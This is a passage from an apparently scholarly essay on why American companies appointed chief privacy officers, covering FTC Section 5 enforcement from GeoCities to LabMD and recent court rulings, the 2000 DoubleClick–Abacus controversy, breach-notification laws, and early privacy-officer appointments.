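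Diversity training and rating managers on diversity, both meant to reduce bias, had the least effect. Mentoring and networking programmes, meant to reduce isolation, had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for results, through an affirmative action plan, a diversity committee or full-time diversity staff. After an employer created a committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19 percent, a black woman by 27 percent and a black man by 12 percent. These are proportional changes from low starting points. At a company where 1 percent of managers were black women, a 27 percent rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.3 percent.

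Training, mentoring and the other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had made someone responsible. The privacy equivalent would be a company whose annual training has little effect until someone is assigned to check whether product teams follow it. This view of such programmes is more encouraging than Edelman's, but compatible with it.

The comparison over time accounts for permanent differences between workplaces, such as industry or location, but not for everything that changed when the committee arrived. A new chief executive who cared about diversity might have created the committee and also promoted more women, and the committee would then get credit for the executive's promotions. The survey also relied on employers to report when they had adopted practices, in some cases decades earlier.

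"Responsibility" in this study includes committees as well as specialists with a title. A committee can include department heads, who control hiring and promotion in their own units and do not have to persuade anyone else. This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's view that the head of a business unit should answer for privacy, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a lone officer can change a company by being well informed.

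In *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015), Dobbin, Daniel Schrage and Kalev studied the effects of personnel reforms in 816 workplaces over about 30 years. They argued that managers resist reforms that restrict their discretion, and found adverse effects from job tests, performance ratings and grievance procedures. Monitoring by diversity managers and federal regulators improved the effects of these reforms. An internal advocate and an outside regulator may therefore work best together, with the advocate watching decisions that the regulator would never see.

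A similar study of privacy officers would need an outcome as easy to count as the number of women in management. Companies do not file annual reports on how much unnecessary data they collected, and no government database shows when an officer has persuaded a team not to record phone locations. Counts of fines or data breaches could mislead, because a diligent officer may find and report breaches that a careless company would have missed.

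In the 2006 study, employers covered by federal affirmative action rules also saw stronger effects from some of their programmes. The rules typically required these employers to make a manager responsible for compliance, a duty closer to an item on a checklist than to a vague mandate. The result therefore gives some support to the view that German privacy officers owed their authority to the statute that created their posts. But these employers also had more to fear from the government than others did, because many were federal contractors and could lose their contracts.

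## The enforcement record of the Federal Trade Commission

A company that mishandled personal data usually faced no financial penalty the first time the FTC caught it, unlike the federal contractors in the diversity study. If a vague legal threat gave privacy officers their influence, companies must have had other reasons to take the FTC seriously, and must also have been unsure what it required.

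### What Section 5 forbids

Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and Congress left the FTC to work out what those words cover. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). In 1914 a Senate committee considered listing the forbidden practices, but concluded that businesses could invent others even after it had written 20 into the law. The original Act dealt with unfair competition, and in 1938 Congress added the words that protect consumers.

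Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC has to show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company that promises to use phone locations only for driving directions, and then sells them to advertisers, has probably deceived its users even if its sales department never read the promise.

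A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Under a test that Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test's history shows that a regulator can use a vague mandate boldly only as long as Congress tolerates the results. Judge Gerald Tjoflat (2018) describes in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* how the FTC tried in 1978 to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly on the grounds that it was immoral. Congress refused to fund the agency, which had to close for several days, and in 1980 the commissioners set out the narrower test in a letter to two senators.

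### From accurate notices to privacy programmes

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in August 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted home pages for more than 2 million members. Its registration form described questions about income, education and occupation as optional, and the company told members it would not release their answers without permission. The FTC alleged that marketers had received the answers anyway. GeoCities settled, agreeing to post a clear privacy notice and to obtain parents' consent before collecting data from children aged 12 and under.

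For adults' data, the duty was modest. *Is TRUSTe Trustworthy?*, an essay written for The Ethical Spectacle soon after the settlement, cites an unnamed FTC attorney who explained that the agency required websites to disclose their privacy policies but did not dictate what those policies should be. In its new notice, GeoCities told members that it would release their names and addresses if they accepted promotional material. A company could meet this duty by having someone check its notice for accuracy.

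In June 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly emailed the 669 subscribers to a service that reminded people to take their medication, including the antidepressant Prozac, and accidentally put every address in the "To" line. The FTC alleged that Lilly's promise of confidentiality was deceptive because the company had not taken measures "appropriate under the circumstances" to keep it. Lilly had not trained its staff properly, the employee had never written a program like the one that sent the email, and nobody with experience had tested it. The company had also broken several of its own written security procedures, and the FTC counted this against it. In the discrimination cases that Edelman studied, by contrast, judges came to accept written procedures as evidence of compliance.

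In August 2002 the FTC went further with Microsoft's Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one account. The agency alleged that Microsoft had overstated Passport's security, although its chairman, Timothy Muris, knew of no breach. "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act," he said in the FTC's announcement (2002). eWeek's *Feds Chide Microsoft's Passport* reported that Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, told reporters that security that seemed reasonable when Passport launched in 1999 no longer did. Microsoft had just settled the case, so Smith had good reason to describe its earlier conduct as reasonable at the time. Even so, if one of the best-advised companies in America could not tell what Section 5 required, the duty was vague in practice as well as on paper.

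By 2009 the FTC could pursue a company for a disclosure that was accurate but hard to find. Sears paid customers $10 to install "research" software that it said would confidentially track their online browsing. The software recorded far more than that, including bank statements and prescription records. Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a long licence agreement at the end of a multi-step registration process, and the FTC alleged that this was deceptive. The FTC's final order required Sears to destroy the data, and to describe any future tracking software prominently, before installation and outside the licence agreement. A lawyer could no longer protect a company by putting the awkward facts somewhere in the documents, so someone had to judge what customers would actually understand.

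The FTC also began to object to the design of products. In a 2011 case against FrostWire, a maker of file-sharing software, it alleged that the default settings exposed users' files to the public. The settlement required the company to issue patches for older versions. The same year, Google settled a case over Buzz, a social network built into its email service. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how Google had to create a "comprehensive privacy program" covering new and existing products, put someone in charge of it, identify risks, train employees and submit to outside assessments. Facebook accepted a similar programme in an order that became final in 2012.

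Over thirteen years, the FTC moved from checking a company's privacy notice to supervising how it developed products. Its orders also required companies to name the people responsible, as Lilly's order had in 2002. Some of the privacy staff's authority at these companies may therefore have come from a specific written obligation, as it may have in Germany.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken the 2012 order, and to accept new oversight and certification requirements. Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove (2019) report in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* that some critics thought even this was trivial beside Facebook's profits, and that two commissioners dissented. The sum was more than 200 times the FTC's previous record for privacy, but it cannot explain the influence of the American privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan began interviewing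 in 2008, because those officers worked under a much smaller financial threat.

### Why a first violation was usually free

In most cases, FTC staff investigated, generally in private, and drafted a complaint and a proposed order. The company could fight the charges before an administrative judge or in federal court, or it could sign a consent order, which settled the case without an admission of liability. If it signed, the public had a month or two to comment before the commissioners decided whether to make the order final. Solove and Hartzog reviewed 154 complaints, and all but six came with a settlement.

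The company had to stop the practice described in the complaint and keep records showing that it had. Depending on the case, it might also have to delete data, notify customers or rewrite its privacy policy. When the order required a security or privacy programme, an independent professional usually had to assess the programme every two years and certify that it worked, though this requirement does not show how rigorous the assessments were. In 86 of the 154 cases, some of the terms lasted for 20 years.

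Congress never gave the FTC general power to fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The agency can seek civil penalties for breaches of its formal rules and of certain statutes, such as the one on children's data, but under Section 5 it generally has to obtain an order first and can seek penalties only if the company violates it. Neowin's *U.S., Microsoft Settle Privacy Charges*, a repost of a Reuters report, notes that Microsoft paid no fine over Passport but that future penalties could mount quickly because the service had more than 200 million users. At the 2002 maximum of $11,000 per violation, one violation per user would have come to more than $2.2 trillion.

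In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, then the FTC's largest privacy fine, for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser in breach of its Buzz order. The fine equalled about five hours of Google's revenue, which had been $37.9 billion the year before. Solove and Hartzog found no other case among more than 170 in which a company had paid a civil fine for breaking an earlier order through violations of Section 5 alone. State governments were sometimes quicker to demand money. Lilly paid the states involved $160,000 over the Prozac email, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Eli Lilly Fined for Accidental Disclosure of Personal Information* (2002).

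Solove and Hartzog suggest that companies may have feared two decades of demanding audits more than fines. They doubt that bad publicity had much effect, because the general public rarely noticed FTC cases. They think the damage to a company's reputation was mostly among privacy professionals and business partners. That audience was small, but it included the people whose opinion a privacy officer cared about.

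The chance of facing a case varied greatly. The agency filed about 170 complaints in a decade and a half, or some 11 a year for most of the American economy, so a small retailer could reasonably have ignored it. In the model of uncertain standards described earlier, a firm in that position does nothing. But Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and MySpace all ended up under orders. The threat was real mainly for large, well-known companies, which were also the most likely to employ a leading privacy officer.

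### Settlements as precedent

Solove and Hartzog argued that the duty was less vague than it looked, because companies could read the FTC's settlements much as lawyers read court decisions. Legally, a consent order works like a contract between the agency and one company and does not bind anyone else. But the FTC had few other ways to announce what it expected. Congress had made the FTC's general rulemaking procedure so burdensome that by 2010 the agency had not used it to start a new rule for 32 years. The agency therefore published each complaint and order, and former officials told Solove and Hartzog that it chose cases to send a message to similar companies. Toby Levin, a senior attorney there until 2005, said that internal memoranda cited earlier complaints and orders as precedent.

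Private lawyers studied the FTC's orders, as the agency had hoped. Chris Wolf, who ran the privacy practice at a large law firm, read each one as soon as it came out. Joel Winston, who had left the FTC for private practice, was surprised by how closely lawyers analysed each word for hidden messages. Solove and Hartzog found hardly any inconsistencies between settlements. They concluded that the FTC's standards had become so specific that they resembled rules.

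Their witnesses were well placed to know how lawyers used the settlements, but also made their living interpreting them. Other lawyers were less impressed. Solove and Hartzog quote Michael Scott, who thought the FTC's unfairness cases on data security were "seemingly filed at random". Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, called the case-by-case method a failure and asked for formal guidelines. Joshua Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time, but he and Jan Rybnicek were writing mainly about competition.

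Courts develop precedent by deciding disputed cases, but the FTC avoided those. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close case on data security to the commissioners. The settlements therefore identify conduct well beyond the legal limit without showing exactly where that limit is. A privacy officer who had read them all would know to encrypt stored card numbers, but might still not know whether the company could sell phone locations collected for driving directions.

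The settlements could raise a privacy officer's standing only so far. Many law firms sent clients detailed alerts about each new case, so knowing the past settlements did not make an officer hard to replace. Officers had more to offer when a new product resembled none of the earlier cases, since an outside lawyer would know less about how the product worked. If the standards had hardened into rules by 2014, Bamberger and Mulligan's theory implies that officers should by then have been losing some influence.

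### Vagueness in court

Wyndham, a hotel company, was one of the few to fight the FTC. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card information for more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham stored card data in readable text and left out firewalls at critical points, and at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both username and password. Wyndham replied that the unfairness test gave the FTC no authority over cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies which precautions to take.

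The Third Circuit ruled for the FTC on both points before the agency had to prove its allegations. Wyndham had argued that it was entitled to know the agency's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". But it had also insisted that the FTC had issued no interpretation to which the court should defer, so the judges treated the case as an ordinary dispute about a statute. Because the statute was a civil law regulating business, it was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. The judges held that companies had no right to a law without close calls, which means that a company that guesses wrong under Section 5 bears the risk.

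The ruling gives Solove and Hartzog only partial support. The judges agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what Section 5 specifically requires. They found the FTC's complaints more helpful, because these listed what earlier companies had done wrong, and they matched five allegations against Wyndham with similar ones in a 2006 case. But they doubted whether it was fair to expect companies in 2008 to have read such documents. When they asked how a company would have known to look, the FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the agency does, which suggests that the precedents would have had little effect on a company without one.

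*Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), an alert from the law firm Wiley, put the number of FTC data security cases at more than 50. One case still under way was against LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. A music-sharing program on the billing manager's computer, which violated company policy, had exposed a file of personal information about 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that consumers had suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to create a "reasonably designed" security programme.

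In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. Judge Tjoflat, writing for the court, imagined the FTC returning to a judge to complain that LabMD's security programme lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's expert says it does. The judge cannot tell from the order which of them is right. If the judge requires x anyway, the FTC can come back for y and then z, until the court is managing the company's security. Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair. He objected to enforcing an order that set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" when each violation could carry a penalty of up to $41,484.

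The FTC's order against Google used the same phrase, "reasonably designed", for the company's privacy programme, so the decision cast doubt on the wording that made these orders so broad. From 2019 the FTC wrote more specific measures into its security orders, such as encryption and access controls, which made the orders more like checklists.

Together, the two rulings allow the FTC to sue a company under a vague standard but make it risky to seek penalties under a vague order. Fines mostly depended on orders, so the vaguest part of the law carried the weakest financial threat. This is a problem for Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation, which depends on a threat that was both vague and serious. The burden of an investigation and a 20-year order made the threat more serious, but it was still weaker than the phrase "active enforcement" might suggest.

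### Complaints, surveys and workshops

The FTC also put pressure on companies without suing them. In 1998 it surveyed about 1,400 websites and told Congress that only 14 percent of the commercial sites in its general sample gave any notice of how they used personal data. In a similar survey in 2000, 88 percent of a random sample posted at least one statement about privacy. The surveys did not test whether companies kept to their statements, but the FTC could enforce every published statement as a promise. According to the legal scholar Steven Hetcher, whom Solove and Hartzog cite, the agency also threatened to push for legislation unless websites showed more respect for privacy.

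Complaints from campaigners could lead to FTC cases. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) heard about the Prozac email from a recipient. Eight days after Lilly sent the email, the *ACLU Letter to FTC Re: Eli Lilly* (2001) requested an investigation. A coalition that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complained about Passport, as the FTC acknowledged when it announced the settlement. A privacy officer who warned that campaigners would object to a product could point to cases in which their objections had led to 20 years of supervision.

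Campaigners had less control over how a case ended. During the public comment period, the ACLU asked the FTC to fine Lilly, compensate the subscribers and publish the company's future compliance records. Section 5 did not allow the FTC to fine Lilly for a first violation. The request for public records was more practical, since outsiders could not tell whether a programme was working without seeing an assessment.

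Workshops let outsiders argue about the standard itself, and the FTC heard calls for both less regulation and more. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases*, a comment for a workshop on what counts as injury when a company misuses data, praised the agency's flexibility but urged it to move closer to true common law and avoid rigid theories of harm. The FTC's guidance could also matter later in court. In the Wyndham case, the judges noted that a 2007 guidebook had advised businesses against many of the practices in the complaint, although it had not called any particular precaution mandatory.

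### The agency in late 2026

The FTC lost much of its power to recover money in 2021, when the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not let the agency obtain refunds for consumers or make companies give up their profits. That section lets the FTC go straight to federal court for an injunction, and the agency had used it for most of its privacy complaints. The FTC can still seek money by a slower route, in which it must win an administrative case and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Privacy settlements had rarely included money, so the decision hurt the agency's work on fraud more, but it also removed one of the few ways to make a first privacy violation expensive.

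The FTC then lost its independence from the president. It normally has five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, and the law allowed presidents to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, as the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The administration had told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent, so presidents can now remove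 FTC commissioners at will.

A company trying to predict what the FTC will do now also has to predict what the president will do. Much of this added uncertainty is about whether the agency will act, and in the economic model, doubts about enforcement make a firm less careful. The uncertainty may also change whose advice executives want, since someone with White House contacts could be more useful to them than an expert on the agency's past settlements.

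Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described a narrower approach to privacy in a September 2025 speech covered in AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief* (2025). He denied that Section 5 could become an "omnibus privacy law" and dismissed attempts to treat settlements about notice and choice as models of substantive protection. This came close to rejecting Solove and Hartzog's reading. Because the settlements serve as precedent only by custom, officials can stop following them.

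Mufarrige said that the FTC would bring cases only where economic analysis supported them, and stressed that free online services depend on the flow of consumer data. But he promised to investigate companies that bury important privacy information, especially where children are concerned, so the reasoning behind the Sears case still applies. He also wanted the agency to concentrate on subjects covered by specific laws from Congress, including children's data, credit reports and the transfer of Americans' data to foreign adversaries. Because those laws are specific, a company can look up more of what the law requires.

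The states may take over some of the enforcement, since each has its own consumer protection statute and state officials can enforce it without the FTC's permission. But as Solove and Hartzog point out, many of these statutes direct courts to follow the FTC's interpretations, so a narrower federal reading of Section 5 could eventually narrow state law as well.

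## Scandals, complaints and the first chief privacy officers

American companies began appointing CPOs in 1999 and 2000. The FTC had settled only a few internet privacy cases by then, and its 20-year orders against Google and Facebook came more than a decade later, so fear of those orders cannot explain the first appointments. Trade reporters at the time attributed them to public scandal. Some others who worked on privacy in those years say new laws on health records, banking and data transfers from Europe mattered more.

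### Companies before the first privacy officers

In *Managing Privacy*, H. Jeff Smith (1994) studied seven American companies, including insurers, banks and credit card firms, that handled large amounts of medical, financial and consumer data. He found that executives paid little sustained attention to privacy and left middle managers to work out their own practices as new uses for the data came up. Eventually an outside threat, such as a hostile news story or a proposed law, alarmed the executives into writing a policy.

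These companies already had some specific privacy law to follow, since Congress had regulated credit reports in 1970. That had evidently not made their executives think about privacy more generally, which fits Bamberger and Mulligan's complaint about detailed rules. But vague regulation had not helped either, because the FTC had not yet applied Section 5 to personal information. Seven companies are too few to show how common the pattern was, but *Information Privacy*, a later study with a sample from 19 countries, also concluded that most firms wait for an outside threat before they write a coherent policy. It found that companies managed privacy more tightly where governments were more involved. This supports regulation in general but gives little evidence about whether it should be vague or detailed.

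Acxiom, an Arkansas data broker, is a partial exception. It put Jennifer Barrett in charge of privacy in 1991, apparently without a scandal. According to iTnews' *The path of privacy*, Acxiom had just bought a company that compiled consumer data from public records and surveys, and its executives realised that they had to learn how to sell such data appropriately. Barrett expected the project to take 12 to 18 months. She was still doing the job almost 20 years later, when she recalled in the IAPP's *10 in 2010 a chat with Jennifer Barrett* (2010) that it had at first taken up only about a quarter of her time, which she spent mainly on improving the industry's own guidelines for telemarketing and direct mail.

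### A new title spreads

*An Early History of the Privacy Profession* (Clearwater and Hughes, 2013) traces the profession's earliest roots to Germany in the 1970s, but found essentially no active privacy professionals in the 1970s and 1980s. The title "chief privacy officer" (CPO) first became prominent in 1999, when the internet advertising company AllAdvantage gave it to Ray Everett-Church, a lawyer and anti-spam campaigner. CircleID's *Ray Everett-Church* calls him the first corporate CPO, though others say Barrett was the first.

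Richard Purcell, Microsoft's director of corporate privacy, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that internet companies were the first to employ full-time privacy chiefs. The newspaper counted about 100 CPOs in the country, including those at EarthLink and Walt Disney. IBM became the largest company to create the post when it appointed Harriet Pearson in November 2000, according to Marshall's *The Emerging CPO*.

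The new officers soon had a professional association, founded in 2000 and now called the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Hughes, its long-serving head, told Business NH Magazine in *After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing* that it had 300 members when he took over. By its tenth anniversary it had more than 6,500, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *IAPP Explores the Future of the Privacy Profession*, and by 2013 at least 13,000. Members include marketers, academics and civil servants, so these figures overstate the number of privacy officers, but they still show that most of the growth came well after the scandals of 2000.

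### DoubleClick and the Abacus database

DoubleClick placed advertisements on other companies' websites. It used cookies, small files stored on a person's computer that each held a number, to recognise the same browser from one site to the next. If someone read about golf on one site and compared mortgages on another, DoubleClick could connect the two visits but did not know the person's name. Its 1997 privacy policy promised that people who saw its advertisements would "remain completely anonymous".

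In June 1999 DoubleClick agreed to buy Abacus Direct, which kept records of what more than 88 million buyers had ordered from catalogues. *Critics aim at DoubleClick* (Kleinbard, 2000) put the price at $1.7 billion. DoubleClick planned to connect these records to its own browsing profiles through websites where people typed in their names. If the golfer ordered shoes from a participating shop, the company could attach the name on the order to the numbered browsing profile, and then add the golfer's catalogue purchases.

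DoubleClick removed the promise of anonymity from its policy and offered people notice and a chance to opt out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, thought the offer was worthless to most people. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Injunction* to the FTC pointed out that people received the cookies while visiting other companies' sites, so they had no reason to read DoubleClick's policy. The search engine AltaVista carried many of the advertisements but did not name DoubleClick in its own policy. In February 2000, a website for the *Dilbert* television series still told visitors that they were anonymous to DoubleClick.

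*USA Today* disclosed the plan early in 2000 (Baron, *DoubleClick and Internet Privacy*, 2002), and people began to sue. EPIC filed its complaint on 10 February. The FTC had written to DoubleClick two days earlier to say that the company was under inquiry (Parker, *DoubleClick Documents Reveal More Legal, Regulatory Troubles*, 2000). The formal complaint therefore did not start the investigation, although campaigners had been criticising the merger for months.

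DoubleClick disclosed the inquiry to investors the following week. On 17 February Michigan's attorney general moved towards legal action as well, and the shares fell $17.25, or 16 percent, to $89.25 that day (CNNfn 2000). Based on the market value Kleinbard gives for early March, the drop reduced the company's value by about $1.9 billion, more than 80 times the fine Google later paid for breaking its FTC order. Internet shares were volatile that winter, however, and by 6 March DoubleClick's had recovered more than a third of the loss.

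The company resisted at first. Its president, Kevin Ryan, defended its practices on the day the shares fell. Six days later Jonathan Shapiro, who ran the project, told investors that DoubleClick could cope even if Congress required people's explicit consent. It would offer people coupons, he said, and the merchants would bear the cost. Senator Ernest Hollings had a news report of these remarks printed in the Congressional Record (*Internet Privacy*, 2000) as evidence that strict rules would not cripple the industry.

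On 29 February five more campaign groups, including the ACLU, filed a statement with the FTC. DoubleClick's business partners then began to distance themselves from the company. AltaVista announced that it would track only visitors who opted in, and the delivery company Kozmo reportedly tried to end its contract early. Parker's *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan* (2000) suggests that these moves may have prompted DoubleClick's retreat. AltaVista's decision would have been particularly hard to ignore, because advertisements on its site had brought in almost 19 percent of DoubleClick's revenue in the first nine months of 1999.

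On 2 March the chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, suspended the plan. In a statement that Thomas (2000) reposted as *DCLK admits $2 billion dollar mistake*, he said he had made a mistake by planning to merge the data "in the absence of government and industry privacy standards". That absence had allowed DoubleClick to start the project, and O'Connor gave it as a reason to stop only after journalists, campaigners, investigators and customers had made the project expensive.

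O'Connor also said that DoubleClick had never connected names to anonymous browsing. The week before, Shapiro had told investors that the combined database already held between 100,000 and 200,000 profiles.

### What the new officer could change

Six days after the retreat, DoubleClick hired Jules Polonetsky, New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, as its first CPO. According to Parker's *DoubleClick Brings Big Names Aboard to Address Privacy Concerns* (2000), he would report directly to the board, act as a kind of ombudsman for internet users and check the privacy policies of DoubleClick's clients. DoubleClick had no CPO to object when it bought Abacus, and Polonetsky cannot take credit for the retreat.

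He used the crisis to build a department. In an interview with Carson in *DoubleClick* (2012), he advised other privacy officers to "strike while the iron is hot", because getting staff and policies approved takes much longer in quiet times. His team included lawyers, a technologist and a compliance officer, Elise Berkower, who had to get clients' websites ready for an outside audit within a few months. Three large accounting firms carried out five audits between them.

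Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the company's first privacy counsel, remembered facing 21 class actions and 12 investigations by state attorneys general, with no case law or FTC decisions to consult. The GeoCities settlement already existed, but it barely covered joining two databases. "We were making some of this up as we went along," she told Carson. This describes work under a vague mandate well, though it comes from someone whose career the affair helped to launch.

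On 22 January 2001 the FTC closed its inquiry. Its staff wrote in a letter that DoubleClick did not appear to have combined names from Abacus with browsing records from client sites, or to have used personal information in ways its policy did not disclose. Internet News' *FTC Ends DoubleClick Privacy Investigation* notes that the letter was not necessarily a finding of innocence. DoubleClick agreed to explain its invisible tracking images, to warn people that deleting their cookies would cancel their opt-out, and to admit that one of its own sites sold email addresses.

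According to the letter, DoubleClick also now required new clients of one of its targeting products to disclose the tracking in their own privacy policies, and would not switch the product on until they had done so. This answered part of EPIC's complaint about people who never visited DoubleClick's site. Because Berkower was doing this kind of work, the requirement is the best evidence that the new department changed what the company did.

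The class action failed two months later. Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald held in *In re DoubleClick Inc. Privacy Litigation* that a federal law on stored communications did not prohibit the tracking, because the websites that received people's information had consented to DoubleClick's access. She also dismissed the other federal claims. A company that considered only its chances in court could have concluded that it faced little risk.

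With the inquiry over, DoubleClick began to consider how to combine the data after all. A spokesman told Chief Marketer in *An Urge to Merge* that the idea had always remained part of the company's strategy and that executives hoped to have a procedure ready by the second or third quarter. Polonetsky had been CPO for about a year. In December the company closed the profiling business at the centre of the dispute. ClickZ's *DoubleClick Settles with States On Profiling* describes that business as ailing, so its commercial failure may have protected people's anonymity better than Polonetsky did.

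Other companies could learn from this without suffering a scandal themselves. Internet News' *Internet Advertising Bureau Forms Privacy Council* reported in 2000 that internet companies had created the CPO post mostly in reaction to DoubleClick. Polonetsky and Everett-Church became co-chairs of the new council, where CPOs were to meet and lead the industry on privacy. Berkower joked to Carson that everyone in the field had either worked at DoubleClick or knew someone who had.

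### Breach laws and ChoicePoint

DoubleClick's critics could read its privacy policies and see its cookies in their browsers, but they had no similar way to discover that a company had lost a laptop full of customer records or let a thief into its database. Before 2003, a company could often fix such a problem without telling anyone.

California's breach-notification law took effect that year. It requires companies to tell people when an unauthorised person has obtained certain kinds of unencrypted personal information about them, such as a name with a Social Security number. Each notice can prompt a complaint, a lawsuit or a call to a reporter, so lapses that had been technical matters became public.

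Criminals posing as legitimate businesses opened accounts with ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, and bought people's personal records. In February 2005 the company notified about 35,000 Californians, as their state's law required. Officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, and the number of people notified rose above 140,000. ChoicePoint faced congressional hearings and hired a privacy chief, as Datamation reported. DoubleClick had also appointed its privacy chief after a scandal.

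The FTC's case against ChoicePoint ended in 2006 with a civil penalty of $10 million and another $5 million for consumers. The agency could demand a penalty for a first violation because ChoicePoint had sold credit reports, which brought it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The company was penalized under this specific federal law after a specific state law had exposed the lapse.

Other states copied California, and by 2013 almost all of them had a breach law. Swire argues in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* that these laws gave privacy work a large boost, because companies needed lawyers and investigators after a breach and security departments could justify bigger budgets to prevent one. The breach laws complicate the contrast between vague mandates and checklists, because these fairly precise rules created publicity that officers working under a vague standard could use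 to frighten executives.

It also directed their attention to harm from breaches. A company that deliberately sells its customers' phone locations to advertisers has not suffered a breach, so it does not have to notify anyone. An officer whose budget came from the company's fear of breaches would find it easier to spend the money on encryption than on arguing against the sale.

### Did specific laws create the jobs?

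Companies appointed the first CPOs while the federal government was adopting several new privacy laws and rules. Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers customers' financial information, in November 1999. The Clinton administration issued detailed health privacy rules in December 2000 under an earlier statute, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Also in 2000, the United States and the European Union agreed on the Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

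Swire, who was the administration's chief counsellor for privacy in 1999 and 2000, says these new regimes caused companies to hire privacy professionals. He helped write some of the rules, so he knew what they required but may also be inclined to give them too much credit. Pearson's memories of IBM support his account. In *Chief Privacy Officer Profession Grows with Big Data Field*, she recalls that companies' biggest concern in her early days was complying with HIPAA and other privacy regulations.

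If specific laws created the first posts, hospitals and banks should have led the way. The best-known early appointments do not follow that order.

| Company | Business | First privacy chief | Specific federal privacy law at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acxiom | Data broker | 1991 | Credit reporting law covered part of its work |
| AllAdvantage | Internet advertising | 1999 | None written for its business |
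| US Bancorp | Banking | August 1999 | Credit reporting law; Gramm-Leach-Bliley passed three months later |
| DoubleClick | Internet advertising | March 2000 | None written for its business |
| IBM | Computers and services | November 2000 | No general law; health privacy rules followed in December |

US Bancorp is the most useful case, because it belonged to a regulated industry but appointed its chief privacy officer before the main new law passed. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the bank wanted to reassure its customers. Minnesota's attorney general had sued it two months earlier for selling their account information to a telemarketing company. Its executives may also have expected the new law, since Congress was already debating it.

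Five companies are not a proper sample, and these are the ones that journalists and the profession remember. A hospital that quietly gave someone responsibility for privacy would not have made the news. Marshall cites an estimate of 100 CPOs from the research firm META Group, but the firm counted companies in the online sector, so its figure cannot show how hospitals and banks compared.

Events after 2001 support Swire's explanation. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress lost interest in regulating how companies used personal data, and Swire recalls that many of the industry's efforts to regulate itself lost energy once the threat of legislation had gone. The FTC concentrated on concrete harms such as identity theft and weak security. Yet the privacy profession kept growing as the health and financial rules came into force and breach laws spread. Its growth should have stalled if companies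 had employed privacy staff mainly because of general anxiety about privacy.

HIPAA's rules even require each hospital, insurer and other organisation they cover to designate a privacy official. They set no minimum seniority for the role, so a small clinic can give it to its office manager. The specific laws can explain why thousands of organisations needed someone to handle privacy, but not why DoubleClick, which had no such obligation, gave its CPO direct access to the board.

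## Interviews with leading American chief privacy officers

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers to find out what gave some of them direct access to the board. They published the American results in two articles in 2011. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, in the Stanford Law Review, used the interviews to argue about how Congress should reform privacy law. *New Governance, Chief Privacy Officers, and the Corporate Management of Information Privacy*, in Law & Policy, concentrated on how the officers organised their work. Nobody had studied corporate privacy management at any length since Smith's 1994 book.

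### The nine officers

Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to interview the privacy officers whom others in the field copied, so they asked privacy specialists, including academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners, consultants and journalists, to name the leading ones. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*, an article of advice for multinational companies, puts the number of companies at nine. Nearly all were large, but they otherwise had little in common. Only some came under specific privacy statutes. Some of the officers were lawyers, while others had technical or operational backgrounds.

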